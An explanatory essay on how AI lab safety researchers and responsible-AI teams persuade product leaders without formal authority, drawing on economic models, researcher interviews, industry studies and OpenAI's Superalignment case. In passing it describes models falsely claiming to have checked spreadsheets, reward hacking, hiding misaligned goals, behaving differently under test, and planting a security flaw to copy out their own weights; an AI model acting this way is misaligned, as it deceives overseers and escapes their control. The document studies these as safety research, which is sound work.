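In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal needs the agent because he would otherwise do nothing. In a lab, the product may launch on schedule even if the executive does nothing. The approvals in the safety frameworks should prevent this where the risks are severe, but a fault like the false spreadsheet checks would probably not trigger them.

Suppose instead that launching on schedule, with no further information, is worth 0.6B on average to the executive. He will now accept the adviser's proposal only if α is above 0.6, whereas any positive α was enough when the alternative was worth zero. He also doesn't have to wait for advice, because he already has an acceptable option. To change his mind, the tester has to lower his estimate of what the launch is worth, so the evidence behind her recommendation matters more than the recommendation.

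Urgency may also weaken the tester's influence. In the original model, a hurried boss approves the agent's proposal because it is the only one he has. Ten days before a launch, the head of product already has a proposal, which is to launch, and the tester is asking him to stop and investigate.

If the tester reports a fault late, the executive may become suspicious. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modeling it formally, that an agent whose project suits the boss badly might delay proposing it until the boss has little time to scrutinize it, so the boss could read a late proposal as a warning sign. The tester may have found the fault only that morning, but the executive can't easily know that.

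### Evidence the executive can check

The limit on the number of messages applies only to claims that the decider cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from "verifiable disclosure", in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. The tester's logs are much closer to verifiable disclosure, because the head of product can open them and see the model claim to have checked a spreadsheet it never opened.

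Sobel explains a result about such evidence that Grossman and Milgrom established. If a tester who always wants more caution has found the worst possible fault, she will show the head of product her logs, since nothing could help her case more. So if a tester shows him nothing, he can infer that she found something less bad. A tester with the second-worst fault will show her logs too, so that he doesn't assume she found something milder, and the same reasoning applies to each lesser fault. In the end he learns everything, because a tester stays silent only when she has nothing to show. Her bias toward caution doesn't prevent this, because it gives her the reason to disclose.

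The argument depends on the executive knowing that the researcher could have obtained the evidence. If she had time for only 200 conversations, her silence about a rare fault may mean only that she did not find it. The logs also show what the model did but not why, so her bias matters again when she interprets them. Her bias also matters before a training run, when she has no logs to show and the executive can discount her forecast because he cannot verify it.

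An adviser with good evidence may still have a reason to withhold her early findings. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent can share preliminary findings that make it easier for the principal to investigate. She gains from his knowing more only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, she stays quiet unless she expects his favourite project to give her more than 80% of what her own would. Similarly, a tester who gives the head of product half-finished results may help him prepare the case for launching on time. She might prefer to wait until her own case is complete, though by then fewer remedies will be possible.

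Bias can also affect which tests a team runs. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, Pei (2015) finds that an adviser who must spend resources to gather information passes on all of it. Intuitively, she has no reason to gather detail that she could not credibly convey. If the head of product hears only "fine" or "serious", the tester may run only the tests that separate those two. Anyone reviewing her reports would find nothing concealed, but the lab would know less about its model than it could have.

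### Working together more than once

Both models, in their basic form, describe a single decision. But people in a lab meet again at the next launch, and they can talk more than once within a launch. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a long exchange of messages can improve on a single message when the bias is between 0.125 and about 0.35, which includes 0.25, where a single message conveys no information. The result may not tell us much about office life, because in an earlier model of the same kind by Krishna and Morgan, which Blume and colleagues describe, the improvement depends on a first meeting that succeeds or fails at random.

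Over several launches, an executive can compare what an adviser said with what happened next. If she said a fault was minor and it caused no trouble, he has a reason to believe her next time. Her record is harder to judge when he accepts her advice, delays the launch and fixes the fault. Nobody will see the harm the delay prevented, and a sceptic can say there was never any danger.

Ignored warnings can also mislead him. Suppose the tester warns about five separate faults, each with a one in five chance of causing serious harm, and the head of product launches every time. The chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So about a third of the time, a tester with sound judgement will seem to have raised five false alarms. She can protect herself by attaching a probability to each warning, which he can compare with the outcomes, but five launches are still far too few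 to test her judgement.

She can also protect her reputation by objecting less often, but this harms the lab. A tester who has just lost two arguments may let a third fault pass to save her credibility for a worse one. Aghion and Tirole warn that such self-censorship distorts any count of how often superiors overrule their subordinates.

An executive may also follow advice to protect his reputation with subordinates. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who deals with a succession of subordinates and overrules them only on matters important to him. On smaller matters he gives way even when he knows he would prefer something else, because subordinates who expect him to overrule them stop looking for good proposals. For the same reason, a head of product might accept a two-day delay that he thinks unnecessary. If he refused, the testers might put less work into the next evaluation, and he may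 need them to find a fault that would embarrass the company. This reasoning applies mainly to requests that matter little to him, so a safety team that has won ten short delays still has hardly any evidence of whether he would cancel a launch if it asked.

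## How do safety researchers win the cooperation of capabilities teams?

In early 2023, DeepMind's alignment team published an overview of its plans. The projects listed included internal outreach, meaning organised work to inform and persuade colleagues outside the team, alongside interpretability research and tests for dangerous capabilities. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist, led the outreach project. DeepMind's strategy and governance team also listed outreach among its projects.

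### What the outreach was for

The team's account of how AI could cause a catastrophe explains why researchers would spend time on this. On this view, training accidentally produces a capable model with the wrong goals, the model hides them, and the tools for looking inside it are too weak to reveal them. The people who decide what to build may then fail to understand the danger in time. Technical research can address the earlier steps, but the last one requires someone to talk to the decision-makers.

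When a reader asked whether the team had real power to disapprove projects, Krakovna replied that it could not shut them down but could make recommendations and contribute to decisions. She thought the team could still achieve a good deal through relationships with key decision-makers and outreach to build an "alignment-aware company culture".

In an alignment-aware culture, people on capabilities projects know the risks and weigh them without being reminded. An engineer there might question a reward for pleasing users before training begins, and so prevent the 14 false reports that the tester found. Nobody would then have to write a safety recommendation.

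Outsiders know only the outline of what the team did. Krakovna gives introductory talks on alignment, the team advised on projects, and Shah and his colleagues used to survey the company's researchers about AI risk. In August 2022 eight members of the team rated a long list of arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in ruin, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* records broad agreement that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could easily take over, and a split over whether people could cooperate to avoid building one. Two members of the team might therefore have given a colleague different advice on what the company should do.

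Krakovna once discussed how Ought, an outside research organisation, might affect a lab that builds AGI. She supposed a 50% chance that Ought would influence the lab's alignment team and a 20% chance that the alignment team would influence the lab, which makes 10% overall. The numbers were only illustrative, but she was clear that safety researchers persuade each other more easily than they persuade their own companies.

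### What changed researchers' minds

The internal survey included a question about what had changed people's minds about safety over time. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, with "literally just one exception", respondents named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. He didn't say how many people answered, and people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds. A researcher who heard three talks on alignment and then tried GPT-4 might credit GPT-4 alone, even if the talks had taught her what to look for.

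Still, the answers fit what Shah had noticed at the time. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he described colleagues who had joined for interesting machine learning work and had thought little about AGI. By mid-2023 AGI felt like a real prospect to them, and they had become more receptive to arguments about risk. He also called the field "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments", because theories of how neural networks behave have often failed to predict experiments. Researchers who have seen such theories fail reasonably ask for experimental results.

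If the respondents were right about themselves, outreach works best just after a new model has surprised people, but that is also when the technology has become more dangerous and there is less time to prepare. Safety researchers therefore have to do much of their work before anybody wants it. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that safety researchers there are free to start early on problems they expect to look urgent in six or 12 months. He thinks fixes made in a hurry, because a fault is blocking a launch, are often shallower and less effective.

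The survey measured opinions, but an engineer who believes safety is important may still reject a change that puts his own work at risk.

### A hundred constraints on one model

The people who build Gemini have to produce a single set of weights and run it on a single serving system, the software and hardware that answer users' requests. The product must follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and satisfy, by Shah's guess, about 100 such constraints in all. A change intended to improve one can unexpectedly damage another.

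Suppose a safety change has just a 1% chance of damaging each of the other 99 constraints, and that these risks are independent. The chance that it damages none of them is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, so an engineer would be right to expect trouble even if the change looks harmless for each constraint on its own. Real constraints interact, so this is only a rough illustration of why "this probably won't hurt anything" doesn't reassure the person responsible for the model.

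Shah therefore advises people who want safer AI to think of a company as apathetic. Many of them treat AI companies as adversaries, which he considers a mistake. He thinks "well motivated but can only do a few things" is a more accurate description, but that assuming apathy gives better practical guidance. An adversary would reject even a good proposal, whereas an apathetic company may accept one if the researcher spells out exactly what to do and shows that it won't harm anything else the company cares about.

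Nanda thinks many useful changes at a company don't happen even though nobody opposes them, because hardly anyone has the job of searching the whole company for missed opportunities. He now believes he was badly wrong to assume, as he first did, that a safety team could achieve very little. He had reasoned that somebody must already be making any change that would make the company money, and that nobody would allow a change that wouldn't.

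Both men work for the company they describe and may view it favorably. A critic could accept every fact in Shah's account and still conclude that safety ranks too low among the 100 constraints.

### Evidence from the lab's own model

Engineers who distrust conceptual arguments may pay attention when a model they built goes wrong. Under DeepMind's early 2023 plan, if the team found evidence that models were likely to deceive its safety techniques, it could turn that evidence into demonstrations for decision-makers. Shah has said it would change his mind considerably, along with the minds of many others who have a say, if a monitor caught a model planting a security flaw that it meant to use later to copy its own weights out of the company. He wasn't sure that he would ever see this. Krakovna has since moved to work that could produce such evidence, including "honeypots", which are staged opportunities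 for a model to misbehave.

A demonstration can also be less convincing when it is staged. When Shah looks closely at published examples of models scheming, he finds that most look little like a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. The model may instead be playing a villain from science fiction. If the head of an alignment team responds this way, a sceptical product manager will too. The tester's 14 logs are less open to this complaint because the model was doing ordinary office work and nobody had set it up to misbehave.

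Capabilities teams already work by improving numbers, and an evaluation gives them a number to improve, whereas a demonstration shows only that a fault exists. Shah counts evaluations and metrics among the contributions a company can adopt most easily. He says research that explains a phenomenon without measuring or fixing anything will probably go unused unless it concerns a core problem.

People can still argue about a test score. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hacking challenges, one of them through an unintended shortcut. The testers counted it as a success after experts judged that the model could probably have managed the harder route. A product team hoping for a low score might have preferred to throw that challenge out. It helps if the safety and product teams agree on the scoring before either knows the result.

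Nanda values safety frameworks because they can turn an evaluation into a reason to act. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, for example, staff became keen to build protections before they were needed. He calls such episodes "managed crises". They fit the pattern in the internal survey fairly well, because an advance in capability gets people's attention while there is still time to act.

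### Fixes that other people can adopt

In Nanda's experience, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model judge a safety technique by four things: whether it solves a problem they care about, what else it damages, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to build into the existing code. Academic papers often neglect the side effects. For example, a monitor that stops users from planning cybercrimes is of little use if it keeps interrupting innocent conversations.

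To explain why it is hard to build a technique into a model, Nanda recalls a version of Anthropic's Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified that concept inside the network. He imagines doing the same in Gemini with the concept of being ethical. This would take almost no extra computation, but engineers would have to change a complex, highly optimised program that many teams share, and each team would have to check whether the change affected its own work.

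| Change | Extra running cost | Who has to cooperate | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Almost none | The post-training team | An unrelated ability gets worse |
| A monitor that reads the model's text | A second program to run, and perhaps a delay | The teams that run it and respond to its alerts | It interrupts innocent users |
| A change to the model's internal calculations | Very little | Everyone who shares the serving code | Another team's product breaks |
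| A new architecture | Depends on the design | Pretraining, serving and nearly every other team | Almost anything |

Shah recommends properly trying the simplest method that could work. Academics get more credit for novel methods, so they can easily put too little effort into the standard method they compare against, which makes the new one look better than it is. Nanda adds that engineers are much more likely to accept finished code than a request to write it themselves.

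Safety researchers can also choose problems that the product team already wants to solve. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Product managers dislike it because customers get code that doesn't work, and safety researchers worry that it may lead to worse behavior. A monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for cheating helps both groups, so colleagues who want it for commercial reasons will argue for it too. Once it is running, the safety team can add a check for more dangerous behavior without asking for a new system.

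Shah's team has developed a training method of this kind, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Suppose a model writes easy tests for a program and then writes the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to make them easy. MONA rewards each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, so passing the tests doesn't reinforce that decision. This works even if the overseer wouldn't have spotted the trick. The drawback is that the overseer will mark down a brilliant step he doesn't understand.

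Shah guesses that MONA would improve current models overall, partly because they would get separate feedback on each step, though people would have to supply much more of that feedback. His team did not test this in their paper. A post-training lead would probably want to see it tested before agreeing to anything.

### People who can get the work done

Shah says his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, but has more trouble building things without breaking something else. Over the year or two before his interview, the team began to need more software engineers and people content to do the obvious thing, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says the new task is to "land the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation".

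Some of this work belongs outside the alignment team. When Shah spoke, Google DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers for AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model with the wrong goals. One measure he described would give AI agents identities separate from those of the employees they work for, so that an agent would have to request each permission and justify it in writing. Security engineers are well placed to build this because they already manage permissions on the company's systems.

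Dragan's move into post-training put a safety researcher in charge of work that affects every user. But people who move into product teams take on those teams' deadlines, and may gradually adopt their outlook too. Nanda, talking about labs with less interest in safety, said it takes him active effort to hold a view very different from those of the people around him. If a safety researcher spends a year in a product team without a serious disagreement, that may be because she persuaded her colleagues or because she came to share their views.

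Most safety staff at Google DeepMind do little of the persuading themselves, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Nanda. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others supply them with experiments, cheaper techniques and working code. Google DeepMind (2025) also described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that recommends safety measures.

Nanda thinks a senior safety researcher does best as a trusted, neutral technical adviser, and he credits his manager, Shah, with a lot of influence in that role. The adviser has to dismiss scare stories as readily as she raises real concerns, because executives can ignore someone who always objects. Building that reputation takes a lot of time away from research.

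### One change from request to landing

The case of the false spreadsheet checks, which is invented along with its figures, can show how these methods fit together. The launch is ten days away, so the tester has no realistic chance of getting a new round of post-training. She instead asks for a monitor now and new training data for the next model.

She starts by asking an engineer in post-training whether anyone there worries about false reports of finished work. He does, because customers have complained about them. She stops using the word "deception" because it would start an unnecessary argument, and they agree to measure the share of claimed checks that the logs do not support. A program can calculate this, so neither has to rely on the other's judgement. In 1,000 new conversations the share is 7%, the same as in her original 200.

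A safety researcher's monitor compares the model's claims with the logs. It catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. The product handles a million conversations a day, of which 10,000 involve spreadsheets, including all 700 that contain a false claim. If the monitor runs on everything, it catches 630 false claims a day but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the serving team refuses to run it. If it runs only on the spreadsheet conversations, it catches the same 630 with 93 false alarms. She hands over finished code that shows the user a warning whenever the monitor flags a claim. The head of product accepts it because he can still launch on time.

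For the next model, she writes 2,000 training examples in which an assistant admits that it has not checked the figures. In a trial on a small model, false reports fall from 7% to 1%, but the model now denies 12% of the checks it did carry out. She adds examples of truthful claims, which cuts false denials to 2% but raises false reports to 1.5%.

The post-training team then runs its usual tests and finds that translation into Portuguese has got worse for no apparent reason. Shah says that new training data sometimes causes unrelated damage like this. Halving the number of examples restores translation quality but raises false reports to 2%. The post-training lead accepts this version four months after the tester found the first logs.

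She had wanted a fix before launch but got a warning notice, and later most of a fix, without anyone having to overrule the head of product. The post-training team now runs her metric on every new model, so its engineers will notice if the problem returns. If the head of product had refused even the monitor, she could have escalated. Her preparation would not have helped much if the only effective remedy had made every answer a third slower.

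### Three objections

Some critics argue that safety depends mainly on whether leaders will accept measures that require real sacrifices. If they won't, even a safety team with excellent plans can make little difference. Krakovna's rough odds lend this some support, since she too saw influencing the company as the hard part. A defender of patient cooperation can reply that researchers can often reduce the sacrifice, so leaders need less courage to approve a measure. Frameworks may also get leaders to agree to protections before they have to make the sacrifices.

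Shah himself gives a reason to doubt that last point. He thinks companies can get out of their commitments when they want to, so an early agreement lasts only as long as leaders still believe in it. The critics seem right about expensive measures, such as holding back a finished model for months, because good relationships may get a researcher a hearing but don't reduce the cost of the delay.

A second worry is that a visible safety team makes its colleagues careless. Capabilities researchers may take more risks when they assume that the safety team has the dangers under control. Outreach could make this worse by making the team better known. The internal survey provides little evidence on this, because its questions were about what had changed people's minds, not what made them feel safe.

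The team can at least be frank about what it hasn't solved. Shah says that the success of alignment methods on current models is little evidence about how they will do on future ones, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing a system whose arguments people struggle to follow, have not yet arisen. Colleagues who hear this alongside every good result have less excuse for complacency, though the message is awkward for a team that also wants credit for its results.

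Finally, safety work that helps the product may speed up the development of more capable AI. Nanda largely accepts this. Safety researchers and customers both want models that do what people intend, so he suspects that safety work with no benefit to capabilities is usually bad safety work, though he makes an exception for evaluations. He asks whether a project advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

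A critic might object that a company will pay for commercially useful work anyway, so the safety researcher only speeds it up. Nanda replies that the company would do the work late and in a hurry, using the standard remedy of more training examples, which he expects to fail against deception. His argument is strong for monitoring a model's reasoning, where an early start leaves time to develop a method that people trust. It is weaker for the tester's training data, which the post-training team would probably have produced itself once enough customers complained. Researchers have no agreed way to measure which kinds of progress a project advances most, and a researcher who enjoys the product team's gratitude has a reason to judge her own project generously.

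## What have studies of responsible AI teams found about working without authority?

Shah, Nanda and Krakovna were describing their own company. Interviews with people at many companies provide broader evidence, but nearly all of it concerns responsible AI teams, which deal with present harms such as unfairness. Like alignment researchers, these teams usually advise people who are free to ignore them.

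*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is the study most directly about authority. The researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so within the past three years. The interviews took place between February and July 2023 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Half of the participants came from social media companies and half from companies that sell technology to other businesses. The title adapts "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company is willing to release.

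### Measuring a fault and getting it fixed

One applied scientist recalled that when the ethics team joined a major launch to help make the product less harmful, somebody told them, "You have 3 months before we ship," and added that it didn't matter what they found. The company already had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them. Measuring a harm doesn't interfere with anyone's work, but fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying a launch. At one company, the ethics team got a fairness metric into the platform that engineers use for A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a product. Engineers could then see the metric next to the commercial ones, but a participant said that getting them to act on it was a separate challenge. In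 the invented case of the false spreadsheet checks, the post-training team now runs the tester's metric on every model, but she would still need someone on that team to care when the number rises.

The scientist with the three-month deadline also described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw handling them as an exciting feature to sell. After some argument, it kept the feature but followed the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system. The ethics team therefore changed the product only where the product team cared less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss similarly gives way to subordinates on matters that are unimportant to him.

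Both episodes come from one participant, so they show what can happen but not how often. Many other participants could describe their measurements at length but had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions, which makes it hard for advisers to do better after their advice is rejected.

Several participants were content to advise. The same scientist was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide. A model also has to be useful and affordable, the scientist reasoned. Shah's preference for an advisory role is therefore not unusual, although some of these people may have adjusted to having no say.

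Open hostility toward responsible AI teams seems to be rare. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and online seminars on the subject. Their participants mostly found engineers and product managers agreeable. Problems arose when someone had to carry out a recommendation without authority or resources from the company's leaders. Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for this gap between a company's stated policy and its conduct. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so companies may still accept most of the advice they get.

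### Arguments that get a hearing

Ethics staff get further when they can present a harm as another kind of problem. Legal risk works best, because they can then rely on a lawyer's authority. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, since one lawyer who says regulation requires something can override any number of unhappy executives.

Product quality is another useful argument. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a product manager may want to fix the problem regardless of their views on ethics. A public crisis also helps while it lasts. Around elections or during public unrest, some companies gave their ethics teams unusual freedom to change models, and one engineer expanded a fix from such a period into a longer project on sensitive content.

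For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Practitioners were already relying on the fear of bad publicity, and some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem.

A concern that fits none of these descriptions usually leads to no action. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix would clearly hurt the product, and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term, there was "virtually no way" to start the work. When an engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, the product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the platform's total to affect the team's main targets.

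Justifying responsible AI work by company risk or legal compliance can also change which problems get fixed and how. A company that fears offensive output can block words that refer to particular groups of people, which reduces its own risk but erases those groups from the product. When one team shifted its attention to legal compliance, it had less time to make the company's systems understandable to users, something no regulator had asked for.

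### When a contact or a sponsor leaves

Advisers with no formal role in a decision depend on colleagues to tell them about it. One of the first researchers on a new ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that much of the job was building relationships with product teams, and that "folk knowledge" determined which systems the team audited. In Rakova's study, 14 of the 26 practitioners worked alone and 11 volunteered their time on top of their official jobs. Whether colleagues listened to them often depended on their seniority and on whom they knew and trusted. One practitioner sent influential colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to win support.

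Employers seem to know that the work depends on such relationships. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) examined 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 practitioners. They list relationship building among the main skills of a director in this field.

A departing adviser can't simply hand her relationships to a successor. Technology companies reorganise their teams often, and Ali and colleagues found that this cut ethics workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. A new product lead won't necessarily know why his predecessor agreed to a safeguard that slows the product down, even if he is just as friendly.

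Suppose an adviser's influence over a product depends on three people: the adviser, her contact in the product team and an executive who supports them. Each has an 80% chance each year of staying in the same job. If they move independently, the chance that all three are still in place is 0.8³, or about 51%, after one year and 26% after two. Reorganisations tend to move people together, so a real arrangement may last longer than this and then lose all three at once.

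Losing a supportive executive probably does these teams the most damage. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, some teams got money and staff from individual leaders, who also took their side in disputes with product managers. One participant said that without such support the work could be "wiped out overnight". Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some after the interviews.

Relying on friendly contacts can also lead an ethics team to work on the wrong products. The product teams that let ethics staff in were often those whose members already cared about ethics and had time to spare. A rushed or indifferent team may be building something riskier and get no advice.

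### Advice that arrives late

The largest body of evidence on timing comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. About two thirds of the studies used interviews. More than 120 of the 161 reported that companies often give responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. One result is that reviewers have to fit into schedules and budgets that product teams have already set.

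Product teams typically plan two weeks to three months at a time. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that in the vast majority of cases, these teams think about responsible AI only at the end. By then, a thorough remedy, such as collecting new data, could mean missing the launch date, so the participant spent little time recommending such remedies and looked for fixes that engineers could still add. This is sensible for any single launch, but over several launches it may teach product teams that they can safely leave ethics until last.

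Last-minute fixes can be crude. Before publicly demonstrating its forthcoming products, one company blocked a list of terms across all its systems, which broke some of them. Earlier planning would have helped, but product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, even from the ethics staff trying to track them.

Some advisers accept a launch in return for a timetable of later fixes. This lets the company see how people use the product before it decides what to restrict. It also weakens the adviser's position, because once the product is out, the team will want to work on the next feature. Participants who worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had known before release about some of the faults that later dominated the news.

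### Checklists outlast friendships

Many companies have made advice less dependent on individuals by writing it into their procedures. The earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mostly describe individual advocates who improvised. Since 2023, researchers have reported specialised jobs, routine fairness tests and standard documentation, which sometimes counts towards employees' performance targets. In one of the studies, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

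The trend is probably real, but it may partly reflect whom researchers could find to interview once companies had created official roles. The reviewers are also close to their subject, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described an ethics review that was optional at first, when the ethics team had to go "banging on virtual doors" to persuade people to take part. It later became compulsory, like the company's privacy and security reviews, and product teams began to think about possible harms in advance because they knew the review was coming. A compulsory review also applies to new product leads, whether or not they like the reviewer, but the ethics team needed leaders' support to make it compulsory. Ahlawat and colleagues think technical tools depend less on that support,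 because an ethics team and a product team can often agree on one between themselves.

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that compulsory forms don't necessarily make people think. From April to November 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, about 22 hours in total, and interviewed some of the staff. The organisation's governance team had written templates and training material and patiently coached its colleagues. Even so, one data scientist skipped the fairness section while filling in a template, and another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

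The researchers suspect that news coverage has led engineers to associate the subject with race and gender, so a project that involves neither seems safe. They tried to counter this with "sticky stories", short invented accounts of harm caused by the reader's own system. In their opening example, software that schedules lift repairs puts the accessible lift last because hardly anyone uses it, and the one employee who needs it is trapped inside for hours. A language model generates the stories from a description of the system, in steps designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising.

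Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary generated stories, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. Indifference may be easier to shift than the fieldwork suggested. But the researchers measured what people did during the study, and they accept that a lasting change of attitude could take years to observe. The last step of their method also selects the most severe stories, not the most likely ones. A safety researcher who brought such stories to every meeting might lose the reputation for sober judgement that Nanda thinks an adviser needs.

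Informal ties therefore remain useful even where the procedure is strong. A compulsory review gets the adviser a meeting with a team that would never have invited her, but it can't make anyone mention a fault they would rather not discuss. She still needs a colleague who trusts her enough to tell her about it.

### Who pays for an objection

Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers took a considerable personal risk when they objected, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. An adviser who delays a launch obviously sets back colleagues she will have to work with again. If an objection would save the company $2 million on average but carries a 5% chance that she will lose her job, the company should want her to speak, but she may reasonably keep quiet.

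Some volunteers in Rakova's study risked their promotions to investigate models that were about to go into use, and many had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. A few practitioners described stress, and some had left their organisations within a year of the interviews. At a workshop on the early findings, participants recommended protection for whistleblowers and the power to veto AI systems.

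The same risk limits what researchers can learn. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. This may have kept out the people with the worst experiences, although people with a grievance may also have been the most eager to talk. Researchers have also heard mainly from people who work on ethics. Only four of Ali's participants worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and Ahlawat and colleagues recruited only people who worked on ethics. A product manager might have told them that the ethics workers' advice was vague or wrong.

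### Do the findings apply to alignment teams?

The findings about reorganisations, leadership changes and launch deadlines probably apply to alignment teams as well, because these events have little to do with the subject a team advises on. Google DeepMind's evaluators also face short launch schedules, and the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team suggests that safety groups in frontier labs may be no more secure than ethics teams elsewhere.

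Alignment teams may have more technical standing than the ethics staff in these studies, who rarely owned any part of a product. They develop training methods, and Dragan co-leads Gemini's post-training. Working closer to training also gives alignment researchers a chance to object while a change is still easy to make. But technical skill doesn't settle every argument. Nine of the 26 participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* were engineers, and some product teams still insisted that they knew their own systems best. Expertise probably helps most on questions the product team has never studied, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

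On the other hand, alignment researchers often raise concerns about harms that are harder to see. A fairness specialist can point to a screenshot, an unhappy customer or a statute, yet many product leaders have still dismissed such concerns as hypothetical. An alignment researcher may have only a forecast about a future model. The false spreadsheet checks are an easy case, because the tester can use customers' complaints to argue about quality. If she suspected that the model behaved well only during tests, no customer would have noticed anything, and her concern might be as hard to advance as the ones that ethics teams had to drop. But employees of a frontier lab may take a speculative danger more seriously than most software engineers do, and the labs' safety frameworks make the most severe risks a formal part of launch decisions.

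Hardly anyone has tested these comparisons inside a frontier lab. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed concern older prediction and classification systems, not generative AI. They say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and the stakes may produce different working relationships. They also recommend following the same teams over long periods, which few researchers have done. In a frontier lab, that would mean observing work on a model from the first training plans to its release. Companies have little reason to give outsiders that access when they have trade secrets to protect and a launch date to meet.

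## When has safety advice changed a lab's decision, and when has it been set aside?

The practitioners in these studies spoke anonymously, and the researchers rarely named the practitioners' employers. Outsiders can follow three recent cases at OpenAI by name and date. In 2023 the company promised a safety team a large share of its computing power, which the team reportedly never got. Much of that account comes from unnamed insiders. In April 2025, by its own account, OpenAI launched an update that had made some of its testers uneasy. In September 2026 it shelved a new model after researchers raised concerns, though the evidence for this is mainly what one OpenAI executive told reporters.

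### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling "superintelligence", a hypothetical AI more capable than all humans combined. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led it with alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI said it would devote 20% of its computing power to the work. Shapira reported these terms that month in an opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

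The 20% applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its capacity had tripled every year, the promised amount would have been about 7% of the total after one year and 2% after two. The promise was therefore less generous than it sounded, and it should have become easier to keep as capacity grew.

According to Fortune (2024), which spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never allocated the promised computing power. The team instead received far less through the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One source said that nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months, when little would have been due under the third reading. But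 all of the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20%.

The sources also said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz, which was relaying Fortune's reporting. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. Six people giving much the same account is decent evidence, but they may have had similar grievances, and OpenAI has not published a budget that would confirm or refute their account.

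Leike made part of the complaint publicly, under his own name. He explained his resignation in posts on X in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but gave no figures. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied publicly that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. Altman conceded this about safety work in general, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

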